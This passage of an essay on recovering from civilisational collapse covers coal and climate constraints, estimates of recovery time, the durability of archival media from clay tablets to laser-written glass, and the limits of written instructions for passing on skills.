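Electricity is the easier part, since a traditional windmill can turn a generator. Researchers generated more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year this way, while the average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year. Matching that would take almost one windmill per person. Making steel, cement and glass also requires very high temperatures, which coal supplied in the Industrial Revolution. Charcoal can replace coal, and Brazil still makes a good deal of steel with charcoal.

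Making charcoal takes land for growing trees, though. After a collapse, forests would grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, giving a small population plenty of wood. As the population grew, people would need the land for food again. England had this problem by the Elizabethan age, when wood near the towns became scarce and expensive, and people switched to coal. A society without coal would need a population small enough for its forests to support but large enough to run specialised industries. Nobody has shown that any population size meets both conditions.

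MacAskill concludes that the world should stop burning fossil fuels soon, partly to leave some for survivors. Philanthropists could try to protect coal by buying mines and leaving them closed. *Should we buy coal mines?* examined this idea, mainly in the United States and Australia, and found few real opportunities. A large mine would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and some mines cannot legally be sold for this purpose. Rodriguez is much less sure that there would be enough coal for many recoveries than for one.

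### A climate that allows farming

Farming began independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. The leading explanation is that crops needed a stable, temperate climate. This suggests that people who lost agriculture would soon develop it again if the climate stayed suitable.

A nuclear winter would be terrible but temporary. Rodriguez expects survivors to need other food sources, such as fishing and cold-tolerant crops, for a decade at most. Extreme global warming could be worse for recovery even if it killed fewer people at first, because temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. If the heat made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, societies might remain small and poor for millennia. Rodriguez now considers this the main reason to think that permanent stagnation is more likely than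 her original estimates implied.

Coal left in the ground today would help survivors rebuild, but burning it would add to the warming caused before the collapse.

### Whether industry was a historical accident

Unlike farming, industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) discusses a talk in which Karim Jebari argued that industrialisation may have been a "lucky shot". China and Bengal had most of the usual ingredients, including capital-intensive manufacturing, but did not industrialise on their own.

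MichaelA suggests another explanation for why industrialization began only once. Farming spread so slowly that other societies had thousands of years to invent it independently, but industrial methods reached the rest of the world within decades, which left no time for a second industrial revolution. On this view, a single origin is weak evidence that the conditions were unusual. David Manheim replies that earlier societies did not know such progress was possible, whereas survivors living among the remains of aircraft and telephones would know that people had once built them.

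Historians disagree about what industrialisation required. Some think it needed only a growing market of people with money to spend. Others stress natural resources, including those that empires took from their colonies. A third group credits Britain's rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. Parts of this last explanation are also disputed. Some scholars trace the high wages to the Black Death, which killed between 23 and 60 per cent of Europeans, but the economic historian Gregory Clark found that the wage gains disappeared within a century.

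Song China is the hardest case to interpret. Between 980 and 1101, the number of registered households rose from 6.2 million to 17.5 million. The Chinese had movable type, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, and iron production soared. Growth then stalled in the thirteenth century as the dynasty fell. If China was on the way to an industrial revolution and war interrupted it, survivors of a collapse would have good prospects of industrializing again. If China lacked some rare ingredient, survivors might wait a very long time for it to appear. Only one industrial revolution has ever happened, which is too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

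### Estimating the time to recovery

Rodriguez nevertheless tried to quantify recovery in a draft written in 2019 and 2020. She released it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. She assumed that survivors would lose both industry and farming, regain farming quickly, and then have to industrialise again.

It took roughly 10,000 years to get from farming to industry the first time, and Rodriguez uses this as the average wait in a rerun of history. She assumes that the wait follows an exponential distribution, so industry has the same chance of beginning each year until it does. This gives a 90 per cent range of about 500 to 30,000 years. In the pessimistic version, Britain was lucky and only one rerun in ten would produce industry within 10,000 years, so the average wait is about 90,000 years.

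Survivors would have some advantages and disadvantages compared with the first farmers. Rodriguez estimates how much each would change the speed of recovery.

| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
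| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All five multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

The best guess is 100 to 3,700 years, found by dividing 10,000 years by the combined figures. The pessimistic guess starts from 90,000 years instead and comes to 1,000 to 33,000 years. Both ranges are too narrow because they are based on the average wait, and the actual wait could be much shorter or longer.

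The survival of institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, is by far the largest factor, though Rodriguez calls this part of the argument very speculative. Without this factor, the best guess for the recovery time becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Books could save survivors from rediscovering chemistry, but they at most halve the estimated time. This may understate their effect because the factors overlap. People a few centuries after a collapse might know about the scientific method only because someone had written it down.

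Rodriguez then uses these recovery times to estimate the chance that people would recover before dying out from natural causes. She puts the annual risk of such an extinction at 1 in 870,000, based on the long record of the genus *Homo*. At that rate, people have about a 96 per cent chance of lasting 33,000 years and a 99.99 per cent chance of lasting 100 years. Her own range for recovery is 97 to 99.99 per cent. A much more cautious limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, based only on the record of *Homo sapiens*, lowers the range on the pessimistic timetable to between 32 and 93 per cent.

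This calculation assumes that survivors will eventually industrialise unless natural extinction comes first. It therefore excludes the possibility that heat, scarce fuel or a small population could keep a society from ever industrialising. The high odds give good reason to think survivors would have enough time, but little reason to think every obstacle is temporary. MacAskill's "well over 95%" needs a separate argument that permanent obstacles are unlikely. The remaining coal and scrap provide part of that argument, at least for a collapse that happens soon.

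### Recovery after earlier collapses

Ben Garfinkel, whom a reader quotes in the discussion of MichaelA's post, argues for optimism on historical grounds. Complex societies developed independently several times, and people recovered from the Bronze Age collapse and the fall of the Roman Empire after a couple of thousand years. A delay that long would be well within Rodriguez's best guess.

Some techniques stayed lost for nearly as long even though examples of them survived. The Pantheon still stood in Rome, but according to Rodriguez, builders mostly could not make concrete structures again until 1824. A civilisation can therefore recover as a whole while particular techniques stay lost for a very long time.

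MichaelA gives good reasons not to rely too heavily on Rome as a precedent. Its decline was gradual, much of the world was unaffected, and even the regions that suffered kept many elements of civilisation. A global collapse might leave no prosperous neighbour to trade with or learn from. But the damage would probably be uneven, and a nuclear war that ruined farming in the north could spare parts of the Southern Hemisphere. If one region kept its power stations and universities, industry could spread from there, much as it once spread from Britain, instead of having to be invented again.

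According to Penguin, Kemp thinks past collapses were usually good for most people because they broke up unequal and extractive states. A peasant might have stopped paying taxes when an empire fell, but people in a modern city would soon run out of water and food if the power grid failed. So the evidence that ordinary people often coped well with earlier collapses is a poor guide to how they would cope with a modern one.

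All these examples are also preindustrial. Past societies regained cities, trade and writing, but none has lost an industrial economy everywhere at once and then rebuilt it.

### A simulation of ten futures

There are no real cases to study, but *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures for humanity. It runs each one 200 times over 1,000 simulated years, with small random variations, and measures the share of time in which society is active. The work was partly meant to help the search for life on other planets, since a civilisation that keeps collapsing would be harder to detect.

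The model tracks a stock of resources, R, and a level of technology, T. In every active year, T rises by a fixed amount and R falls by a fixed amount:

T → T + r

R → R − δ

Society collapses when resources run out. In some futures, a random disaster can also cause a collapse in any year. A collapse reduces technology to a fraction c of its previous level and sets resources to zero. Society is then idle for a fixed number of years. After that, a fraction f of the original resources returns and growth resumes.

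One of the futures, Ouroboros, starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so they last about 615 years. After the first collapse, society is idle for 70 years. It then gets back 35 per cent of the original stock, or 280 units, which last about 215 years. A second collapse and another 70 idle years bring the total to about 971 years, leaving 29 active years before the 1,000-year period ends. By this hand calculation, society is active for about 860 years, or 86 per cent of the period, compared with the average of 87 per cent that Blanco and colleagues report.

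This result looks better than the long-run pattern because the first stock was full. If the simulation continued, each cycle would have 215 active years and 70 idle ones, so society would be active only about 75 per cent of the time.

Across the ten futures, the active share ranges from 38 to 100 per cent. Seven collapse in every run. Two, Golden Age and Out of Eden, never collapse, because the researchers set both their resource use and their risk of disaster to zero. Living with the Land has the lowest active share. The paper describes it as a low-impact society but assigns it the highest rate of resource use of the ten, 2.5 units a year. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that the values for collapse and recovery are assumptions, so the results cannot show which kind of society would last longest.

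The simulation cannot settle the dispute about permanent collapse either, because recovery is built into its equations, much as it is in Rodriguez's estimate. In all ten futures, some resources return after a fixed delay, regardless of what happened before.

### Why the simulation cannot value an archive

Blanco and colleagues find that the two settings that generally matter most in their model are how fast society uses resources and the recovery fraction, f. They say people could raise f with "recovery kits", collections of essential knowledge for rebuilding. That claim would be important evidence for archives if the model supported it.

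In the equations, however, f restores resources and has no effect on knowledge. A seed vault fits f quite well, because seeds are a physical stock survivors could use. The closest thing to surviving knowledge is c, the share of technology that society keeps after a collapse. The researchers left c out of their tests of which settings matter because it had a "negligible effect" on every result.

Changing one setting at a time in Ouroboros, without the random variations, shows why.

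| Change | Collapses in 1,000 years | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 86% |
| Recovery fraction rises from 35% to 60% | 1 | 93% |
| Idle period falls from 70 to 20 years | 2 | 96% |
| Resource use falls from 1.3 to 0.7 a year | 0 | 100% |
| Technology kept falls from 60% to nothing | 2 | 86% |

In the model, technology never affects how many resources society can find, how fast it uses them, when it collapses or how soon it recovers. The score measures only whether resources remain, so a society that forgot everything in each collapse would score the same as one that kept most of its technology. In the ordinary Ouroboros case, technology starts at 1, nearly doubles before the first collapse, and ends the 1,000 years at about 0.93. Society ends less advanced than it began, but it still counts as active for 86 per cent of the time.

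Therefore, neither the negligible effect of c nor the large effect of f is evidence about the value of archives. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they omit the link between technology and resources, and give the example of fusion power, which would increase the resources a society could use.

A stronger argument for an archive is that it might shorten the idle period. Survivors who could understand its instructions might restart industry sooner than people who had to work out what the instructions meant. In Ouroboros, cutting the idle period by 50 years raises the active share by ten percentage points. But the model gives no reason to think an archive would save 50 years, or even five. To estimate an archive's value, researchers would have to make the length of the idle period depend on what survivors know, then find evidence of how strong that effect is. Experiments could provide some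 of that evidence, for example by timing how long groups with and without written instructions take to smelt iron or build a working generator.

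## Which records would last without maintenance

An archive can speed up a recovery only if it lasts until someone needs it. Rodriguez's best guess was that survivors would take 100 to 3,700 years to regain industry, and for much of that time there might be no electricity, archivists or factories making spare parts. Most of today's digital records are on drives and tapes that fail within decades. Some older materials have lasted for millennia, and a few new ones might too.

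### Baked clay and repeated copying

In 612 BC the Babylonians sacked Nineveh, the Assyrian capital, and the library of King Ashurbanipal burned. The fire baked the clay tablets as a kiln would, and 33,000 of them survive, according to History Today. The library also held texts on wooden boards coated with wax, but the University of Hamburg's *Libraries to preserve scholarly works* (2021) explains that these have perished. Nobody chose which texts would last, and the remaining tablets are mostly about divination, prayer and ritual.

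Stone also needs little care. Scientific American's *How to send a message to future civilizations* describes hundreds of stones on Japan's north-eastern coast that mark past tsunamis, some from 600 years ago. The 2011 tsunami swept some of the stones away.

Greek and Latin literature survived on perishable materials because people kept copying it. Copying nearly stopped between 550 and 750, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Levels of Greek and Latin Literary Activity*, so the survival of many texts depended on old manuscripts lasting until scribes started again. Much of the literature was lost. According to Prospect, only six or seven of Aeschylus's 70 to 80 plays survive, and many famous works each come from a single medieval manuscript in a single monastery.

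Scribes made the most copies of the books that schools used. Livy's history of Rome was too long for the classroom, and only 35 of its 142 books survive intact, according to Brewminate. The Yongle Encyclopedia, compiled in China under the Ming dynasty, filled 11,000 volumes, which made copying it a huge task. Smithsonian Magazine reports that 3 per cent of the text survives.

Most surviving Greek texts lasted through long chains of copies in the original language. Only a tiny number survive solely in translation, and not all of those translations are Arabic, according to Kiwi Hellenist (2020), a blog on the classical world. Scientific American credits most of what historians know about Greece and Rome to scholars in the Abbasid Caliphate who translated Greek scrolls, which the blog calls a myth.

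### Counting the texts that vanished

*Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimated what share of medieval tales of heroes and knights disappeared, which lists of famous losses don't show. It used a method from ecology. An ecologist who sees many species only once during a survey can infer that others went unseen. The paper treated each tale as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. If many tales survive in only one manuscript, others have probably survived in none.

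The estimate, called Chao1, is

original works = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of works that survive, f₁ the number that survive in exactly one manuscript, and f₂ the number that survive in exactly two. Across six languages, 799 works survive, 326 of them in one manuscript and 143 in two. The formula gives 326² / (2 × 143), or about 372 lost works, and an original total of about 1,170. So roughly 68 per cent of the works survive. An extension of the method suggests that only 9 per cent of the manuscripts do.

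| Language | Surviving works | Surviving manuscripts | Share of works that survive | Share of manuscripts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 188 | 449 | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| German | 128 | 1,088 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 295 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| French | 222 | 1,473 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Dutch | 75 | 167 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| English | 69 | 176 | 38.6% | 4.9% |

More than three times as many manuscripts survive in French as in Irish, but French seems to have lost a much larger share of its works. Kestemont and colleagues attribute this partly to evenness, meaning how equally the copies were spread across the works. If a disaster destroyed nine in ten manuscripts at random in a library with ten copies of each of ten works, six or seven works would probably survive. If the library instead had 91 copies of one work and one copy of each of the other nine, only about two works would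 probably survive. The evidence for this explanation is partly circular, because the number of single-copy works affects both the survival estimate and the measure of evenness.

Chao1 estimates only the minimum number of lost works, and it is unreliable for small collections. Macedo's *Modeling the Invisible* applied it to 23 chivalric works from Spain and Portugal and estimated that about 40 per cent of the original works survive, but the margins of error were very wide.

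### The half-life of a manuscript

We can learn little about when lost manuscripts disappeared by counting the ones that survive today. In *On the Transmission of Texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) simulated the copying and loss of manuscripts of French tales of chivalry. In every three-month step, each manuscript had a small chance of being copied and a small chance of being lost. Copying stopped after 250 years, as it did after the arrival of printing, and losses continued for another 250. The researchers looked for copying and loss rates that produced realistic results, such as the right number of surviving manuscripts per tale.

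In the best-fitting runs, scribes copied a typical manuscript about twice before it perished. Half of all manuscripts disappeared within 40 to 60 years, but the half-life of a text was about 500 years. Copying therefore made a text last roughly ten times as long as a single manuscript.

A text was most vulnerable at the start, when accidents could destroy the few copies that existed. If each manuscript produces two copies on average, a text that begins as a single manuscript has an even chance of eventually dying out. With five independent manuscripts at the start, the chance falls to (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

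Camps and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the French works and about 1 per cent of the manuscripts survive. Their figure for works is close to Kestemont's, but their figure for manuscripts is five times lower. Historians using other evidence estimate that 3 to 7 per cent of manuscripts survive, which is closer to Kestemont's figure. The simulation also spreads copies among texts more evenly than medieval scribes did, so its half-lives are only approximate. They can still help estimate how long scattered books would last if nobody looked after them.

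### Drives, paper, film and metal

Digital storage needs a lot of maintenance. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages and other digital material, replaced 2,453 hard drives in 2015, nearly seven a day, according to Momméja (2024), in *Time, bits, and nickel*. At the time of that count, its longest-serving drive had run for less than seven years. Scientific American puts the lifespan of magnetic media at about a decade. *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures* puts that of hard drives and solid-state drives at several decades. On either estimate, nearly all of these media would have failed before survivors rebuilt a computer industry.

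Acid-free paper can last for centuries if it stays dry, but the acidic paper common in books from the later nineteenth century and much of the twentieth turns brittle within decades. Microfilm on a polyester base should last about 500 years in cool, dry storage, and people can read it with only light and a strong lens.

The Arctic World Archive stores archival film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, where it stays cold without relying on refrigeration. GitHub, which hosts software projects, deposited its Arctic Code Vault there in 2020. The vault's 186 reels hold 21 terabytes of code, mostly as patterns of tiny dots that a reader would have to scan and decode by computer.

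Ceramics and metals should last much longer. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) mentions the Memory of Mankind project, which is filling part of a salt mine with ceramic tablets. The Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk is a nickel disk just under eight centimetres across, etched with 14,000 pages in 1,500 languages. Momméja reports that its estimated life is 2,000 to 10,000 years. An introduction on the disk can be read with the naked eye, but the pages require a microscope.

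A nickel library that includes Wikipedia and material from the Rosetta project reached the Moon in February 2024. No weather can damage it there, but survivors would need a space programme to fetch it, and by then they would have rediscovered most of what they needed. Ezell and colleagues propose a lunar archive that would receive updates from Earth by laser and serve people already living on the Moon. It would help only if those settlers could survive without supplies from Earth.

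### How Project Silica writes in glass

Microsoft's Project Silica tried to combine the durability of these materials with the capacity of a hard drive. The team published its main results in *Nature* in February 2026. A laser sends extremely short pulses into a glass plate 120 millimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. Each pulse changes a microscopic spot inside the glass, called a voxel, and leaves the surface intact. The laser writes hundreds of layers by focusing at different depths.

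The team developed two kinds of voxel. In the older kind, the laser makes a tiny elongated hole, and the polarisation of the light (the direction in which its waves vibrate) sets the hole's direction. There are eight distinguishable directions, so each voxel stores three bits (2³ = 8). This works well only in very pure glass such as fused silica, which is expensive and comes from few suppliers.

The newer kind, the phase voxel, needs only one pulse, which slightly changes how much the glass slows light. The strength of the pulse sets the size of the change, and four levels give two bits per voxel. Phase voxels have to be further apart, but they work in borosilicate, the glass used for ovenware. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* adds that the reading device needs one camera instead of three or four.

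The paper's measurements, which *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, quotes at length, show how much capacity the cheaper method gives up.

| | Older voxels in fused silica | Phase voxels in borosilicate |
|---|---|---|
| Usable bits per voxel | About 2.6 | About 1.8 |
| Layers | 301 | 258 |
| Usable capacity of one plate | 4.84 TB | 2.02 TB |
| Writing speed with one beam | 25.6 megabits a second | 18.4 megabits a second |
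| Time to fill a plate with one beam | 17.5 days | 10 days |

The usable capacities are slightly below three and two bits because the system reserves some capacity for handling reading errors. The laser fires 10 million times a second, so 2.56 usable bits per pulse gives 25.6 megabits a second.

Four beams together wrote phase voxels at 65.9 megabits a second, a rate that would fill a borosilicate plate in just under three days. The team's simulations suggest that 16 or more beams could write at once without overheating the glass. At the same speed per beam, 16 beams would fill a plate in about 17 hours.

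Some published accounts get these figures wrong. *Nature*'s press release, which appears as Nature Asia's *Engineering* (2026), pairs the 4.84-terabyte capacity with the 65.9-megabit speed, although they come from different kinds of voxel and glass. It also gives the plate's area as 12 square centimetres, but a plate 120 millimetres square has an area of 144 square centimetres. DSHR's Blog gives the team's write speed as hundreds of megabytes a second, but 65.9 megabits a second is only about 8 megabytes a second.

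### Where the 10,000-year estimate comes from

Nobody can wait 10,000 years to test a plate, so the team heated samples to make the marks fade faster. The method relies on the Arrhenius law, which describes how many physical and chemical changes speed up with temperature:

lifetime = A × e^(E/kT)

Here T is the temperature above absolute zero, k is a physical constant, E is the energy barrier to the change, and A depends on the material. If the law holds, a graph of the logarithm of the lifetime against 1/T is a straight line, so researchers can measure lifetimes at a few high temperatures and extend the line to lower ones.

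The team measured how the marks faded between 440 and 500 °C by shining light through them and recording how it scattered. They then extrapolated to lower temperatures and estimated that the marks would last more than 10,000 years at 290 °C, and longer at room temperature.

A made-up example shows how far such a line must extend beyond the measurements. Suppose the data lasted 10 hours at 500 °C and 400 hours at 440 °C. The formula would then predict about 14,000 years at 290 °C. If the second measurement were 300 hours instead of 400, the prediction would fall to about 4,000 years. Small errors in the oven measurements therefore cause large errors in the estimate. But room temperature is about 270 degrees cooler still, and the predicted lifetime there is so much longer that heat is unlikely to destroy a plate in storage.

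Breakage and corrosion are more likely, but the experiment tested neither. Glass is brittle, and a plate might spend centuries in wet soil under a fallen roof. The test also used phase voxels in borosilicate, so the 10,000-year result applies to the 2-terabyte plate, not the 4.84-terabyte one that headlines tend to pair with it.

### The end of the research project

Project Silica's research director, Richard Black, told a Library of Congress meeting in March 2026 that the research had finished in 2025. His slides, *Project Silica* (Black, 2026), describe the path to a commercial product as "gated only by the laser". Black told Physics World that organisations with archives want media that can survive "benign neglect", and glass seems to suit them well.

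DSHR's Blog praises glass storage but expects it to fail in the market. The lasers it uses will become cheap only if someone buys a great many of them, and archives are too small a market. In 2021 manufacturers earned about $0.5 billion from the leading kind of archival tape, compared with $28 billion from hard disks. Customers also already own tape equipment, and switching to glass would mean spending more now to save money decades later.

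Microsoft has published the methods for others to build on. But for now, a library that wanted to store its collection in glass would need Microsoft's help or its own laser laboratory.

### Capacity against ease of reading

Ezell and colleagues estimate that all the world's books and journal articles would take up about 145 terabytes. That would fit on 72 borosilicate plates, in a stack 14 centimetres high. A Rosetta Disk can hold about 47 books of 300 pages, so the books alone would need more than 600,000 disks.

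The disk is far easier to read than a Silica plate, because a microscope shows ordinary writing on it. The plate shows only faint dots, and the dots in neighbouring layers blur together. Reading it requires a special microscope with a digital camera, a computer running a machine-learning model to identify each dot, and a description of how the dots encode files. A society would have to rebuild much of modern electronics before it could read the plates, so it could not use them to learn how to rebuild those electronics.

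| Medium | Main causes of loss | Likely life without care | Capacity | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives and solid-state drives | Worn parts, fading signals | A decade to several decades | Terabytes | Power, a computer and software |
| Acid-free paper | Fire, damp, insects | Centuries if dry | Hundreds of pages per book | Eyesight |
| Microfilm | Heat, damp | About 500 years if cool and dry | Thousands of pages per reel | A lens and light |
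| Arctic Code Vault film | Heat, damp | 500 years or more if cold and dry | About 110 gigabytes per reel | A scanner and a computer |
| Ceramic tablets | Breakage | Thousands of years | A page or more per tablet | Eyesight, or a lens for small print |
| Rosetta Disk | Scratches, corrosion | 2,000 to 10,000 years | 14,000 pages | A microscope |
| Silica plate, borosilicate | Breakage, corrosion | More than 10,000 years | 2 terabytes | A special microscope, a camera, a computer and decoding software |

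*Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage* describes storing data in glass as directly visible QR codes. This fits less data in the same space but needs simpler equipment.

The best medium depends on when people will need the contents. Instructions for making soap or smelting iron have to be legible without machines. Storing technical research on AI alignment in densely written glass, which needs machines to read, would be much less of a problem, because only a society that already had computers could use the research. Even people who could read either record might not understand it.

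### Losses before any collapse

Digital collections can disappear even when society is working normally. On 26 September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed G-Drive, where about 125,000 officials kept their work files. The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reports that all 858 terabytes were lost because there was no backup, though the ministry believed final reports had survived in a separate system.

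A fire destroyed about eight years of South Korean government files on G-Drive, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*. The article quotes an unnamed source as saying that G-Drive was too large to back up. The files would have fitted on 425 borosilicate plates, but a single four-beam laser would have taken more than three years to write them. Copies on ordinary hard drives in another city would have been a far more practical defence against a fire.

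The other 95 systems in the burned room had backups. But a backup preserves only the data, and restoring a service also requires a machine to run it on. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that none of the destroyed systems had a standby server. Services took 95 days to recover fully. The government now plans to copy its main systems to other data centres, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

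Ordinary negligence caused the fire. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that an official audit found unlicensed subcontractors had moved batteries without switching off the power. Five months earlier, an official had turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. The auditors estimated the damage at 351 billion won, about six times the centre's own estimate.

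Attackers can also shut a collection down. In October 2024 they knocked the Internet Archive offline for several days, although its collections survived.

Governments sometimes remove records deliberately. The Internet Archive's *Archiving Democracy* (2026) reports that from January 2025 American agencies took down documents on education, health and science, and that the entire website of the US Agency for International Development disappeared. In KLCC's *Saving data, saving history. The Data Rescue Project* (2026), Lynda Kellam explains that librarians organised a volunteer network to copy public data because a major health survey had disappeared from a government website.

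The number of removed datasets is impossible to establish, according to the volunteers' website, Data Rescue Project, partly because some pages vanish and later return. dataindex.us' *Former federal data officials answer the question* (2026) confirmed that the government had terminated dozens of datasets, far fewer than the thousands in some reports. Most federal datasets were still intact in January 2026, according to WLRN's *The Trump administration's 'war on measurement' is scrubbing consequential data for Floridians* (2026). The administration described the datasets it cut as redundant, costly or politicised.

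Copies made in time saved a good deal of data. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Public Data Project* copied 311,000 datasets from the government's data portal between November 2024 and January 2025. *SciopStories for WDPD2026* (Henrik, 2026) lists other datasets that volunteers now share, including maps of American infrastructure that are useful in disasters but that the government has withdrawn from public view.

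But the copying was incomplete. When the State Department announced it would remove old social media posts, the Internet Archive's team saved more than 700 accounts on X but missed some. The team says it always misses material and could do better with more money. No archive can save data that a government stops collecting, such as the annual hunger survey that the Department of Agriculture has said it will discontinue.

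Neglect probably destroys more records than fires or politicians do. A Pew study cited by Scientific American found that more than a third of web pages from a decade earlier were no longer accessible. Millions of journal articles are also missing from the major archives, so they could vanish if their publishers ran out of money.

### Many ordinary copies or one vault

A vault protects its contents well, but one flood, war or collapsed tunnel could destroy everything in it. Ezell and colleagues also point out that survivors who don't know about a vault might not find it for a long time. An ordinary book is easier to destroy, but there are books in thousands of towns, where people would come across them without looking.

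The medieval half-life gives a rough idea of how many copies are enough. Suppose copies disappear independently, half of those remaining are lost every 50 years, and nobody makes new ones. The table shows the chance that at least one copy survives.

| Copies at the start | After 250 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 10 | 27% | 1% | Almost none |
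| 100 | 96% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 61% |

A thousand scattered books could be more likely to help survivors than a single vault. If a vault had a 90 per cent chance of lasting 500 years, but survivors had only a one-in-four chance of finding it in that time, the chance that it would help them would be about 22 per cent. For the books, the chance would be 62 per cent, even if each had only one chance in a thousand of lasting.

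Over longer periods, durable material matters more than the number of copies. Doubling the number of paper copies makes them last only one more half-life, or about 50 years, so it takes a million copies to reach 1,000 years with reasonable confidence. A large print run on good paper would probably be enough for the short end of Rodriguez's range. At the long end, either survivors would have to keep copying the text or it would have to be on something like ceramic or nickel. The Long Now Foundation combines durable material with many copies by distributing duplicates of the Rosetta Disk around the world.

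These figures depend heavily on the assumption that copies disappear independently. A climate that rotted paper everywhere, or a regime that burned every copy it found, would make a large print run much less useful. Digital copies are even more obviously vulnerable to a shared failure. Volunteers protected American datasets from any one government by copying them to several countries, but every copy still needs electricity and a working computer. The figures could also be wrong because modern books might last for a longer or shorter time than medieval manuscripts, which people often cut up to reuse the parchment.

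## Whether survivors could use the records

A book that lasts 500 years helps survivors only if someone can use it to make something. *Can Knowledge be preserved in the long run?* (Panigrahy, 2018) proposes that a society still has a technology only if its people can build it. A book that describes a machine is incomplete knowledge if none of its readers can build the machine.

To use the records, survivors have to understand the language and have the tools and materials that the writer took for granted. They also need tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't fully write down. For example, a smith knows from experience what colour iron is when it is ready to work, but a manual may include only the instruction to heat it until it is ready. Digital files also require a working computer, the right software, and manuals that may make sense only to experts.

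Panigrahy concludes that no knowledge can be preserved reliably forever. He or she argues from an analogy with physical decay rather than a proof, and accepts that people would soon rediscover some things, such as basic arithmetic. Survivors would face the narrower problem of keeping or relearning particular skills over a few centuries.

### What a teacher adds to instructions

In *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017) gave 115 students up to 30 minutes to tie an unfamiliar knot. Some had only a finished knot and a picture of it. Others also had a booklet of pictures showing each stage. The rest had all of these and a fellow student who had already learned the knot. That student could explain and demonstrate it but could not touch the learner's string. Raters scored the results from 1 (nothing completed) to 5 (no mistakes) without knowing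 how each student had learned.

| Knot | Finished example | Example and booklet | Example, booklet and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Bend (simple) | 4.78 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Improved Clinch (simple) | 5.00 | 4.85 | 4.80 |
| Trucker's Hitch (hard) | 3.33 | 4.33 | 5.00 |
| Purcell Prusik Loop (hard) | 2.67 | 2.00 | 4.60 |

Almost all participants could tie the simple knots. A teacher helped a lot with the hard knots, but the booklet made no significant difference overall. The booklet had no pictures of hands, so a better manual might have helped more. Survivors could also spend months on a problem, while the participants had only half an hour.

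The teachers had learned from the same booklets earlier in the class, though they could ask the experimenter for help. So instructions that most readers can't follow may still be useful if a few people can follow them and teach the rest.

People can learn some skills easily without a teacher. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* (Caldwell, 2018) describes experiments in which people built better paper planes after examining finished ones made by others, and in which successive groups improved at editing images with only written instructions from their predecessors. Stone toolmaking is harder to put into words. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius, 2018) reports that learners taught by speech alone did worse than those whose teachers used gestures, with or without speech. This suggests that survivors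 might struggle to learn a manual trade from text.

### Fogbank, Roman concrete and instant film

Even experts with good records can struggle to revive a process. In 2000, the US government decided to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads, after having closed the plant that made it. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, most of the original staff were no longer available, so engineers reconstructed the process from historical records.

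The new material was faulty at first. Engineers eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity in the raw material, which modern purification removed. The original workers did not know the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the nuclear agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank and that its expert staff had left. In answers quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency called such problems normal when production of a complex material begins, and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The engineers did succeed, but they had the support of a rich government and a working chemical industry. Survivors trying to rebuild AI could also find the records incomplete, because papers on training and aligning models may omit steps that the researchers never realised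 were important.

Roman concrete was out of use for far longer. Part of the recipe survived because medieval scribes copied the work of the Roman architect Vitruvius, who gave proportions for mixing lime with volcanic ash. *What We Choose to Remember* (Krzyzanowski, 2025) suggests instead that either nobody recorded the formula in detail or the records perished with the empire. Readers of Vitruvius also needed the right ash and builders with experience of large vaults. Researchers are still working out details he left out. For example, Roman builders seem to have mixed in quicklime while it was still reacting with water, which left lumps that later helped seal cracks.

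Machines can be just as unhelpful without their supply chain. When entrepreneurs bought the last Polaroid instant film factory, they found that the formulas were gone and that the firms that made the special chemicals had closed. Krzyzanowski reports that after more than 15 years their film still doesn't match the original. Secrecy can also make knowledge unusable. The Byzantine Empire divided knowledge of its weapon Greek fire among different people, and once the empire declined nobody could put the parts together.

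### How skills decline in a small population

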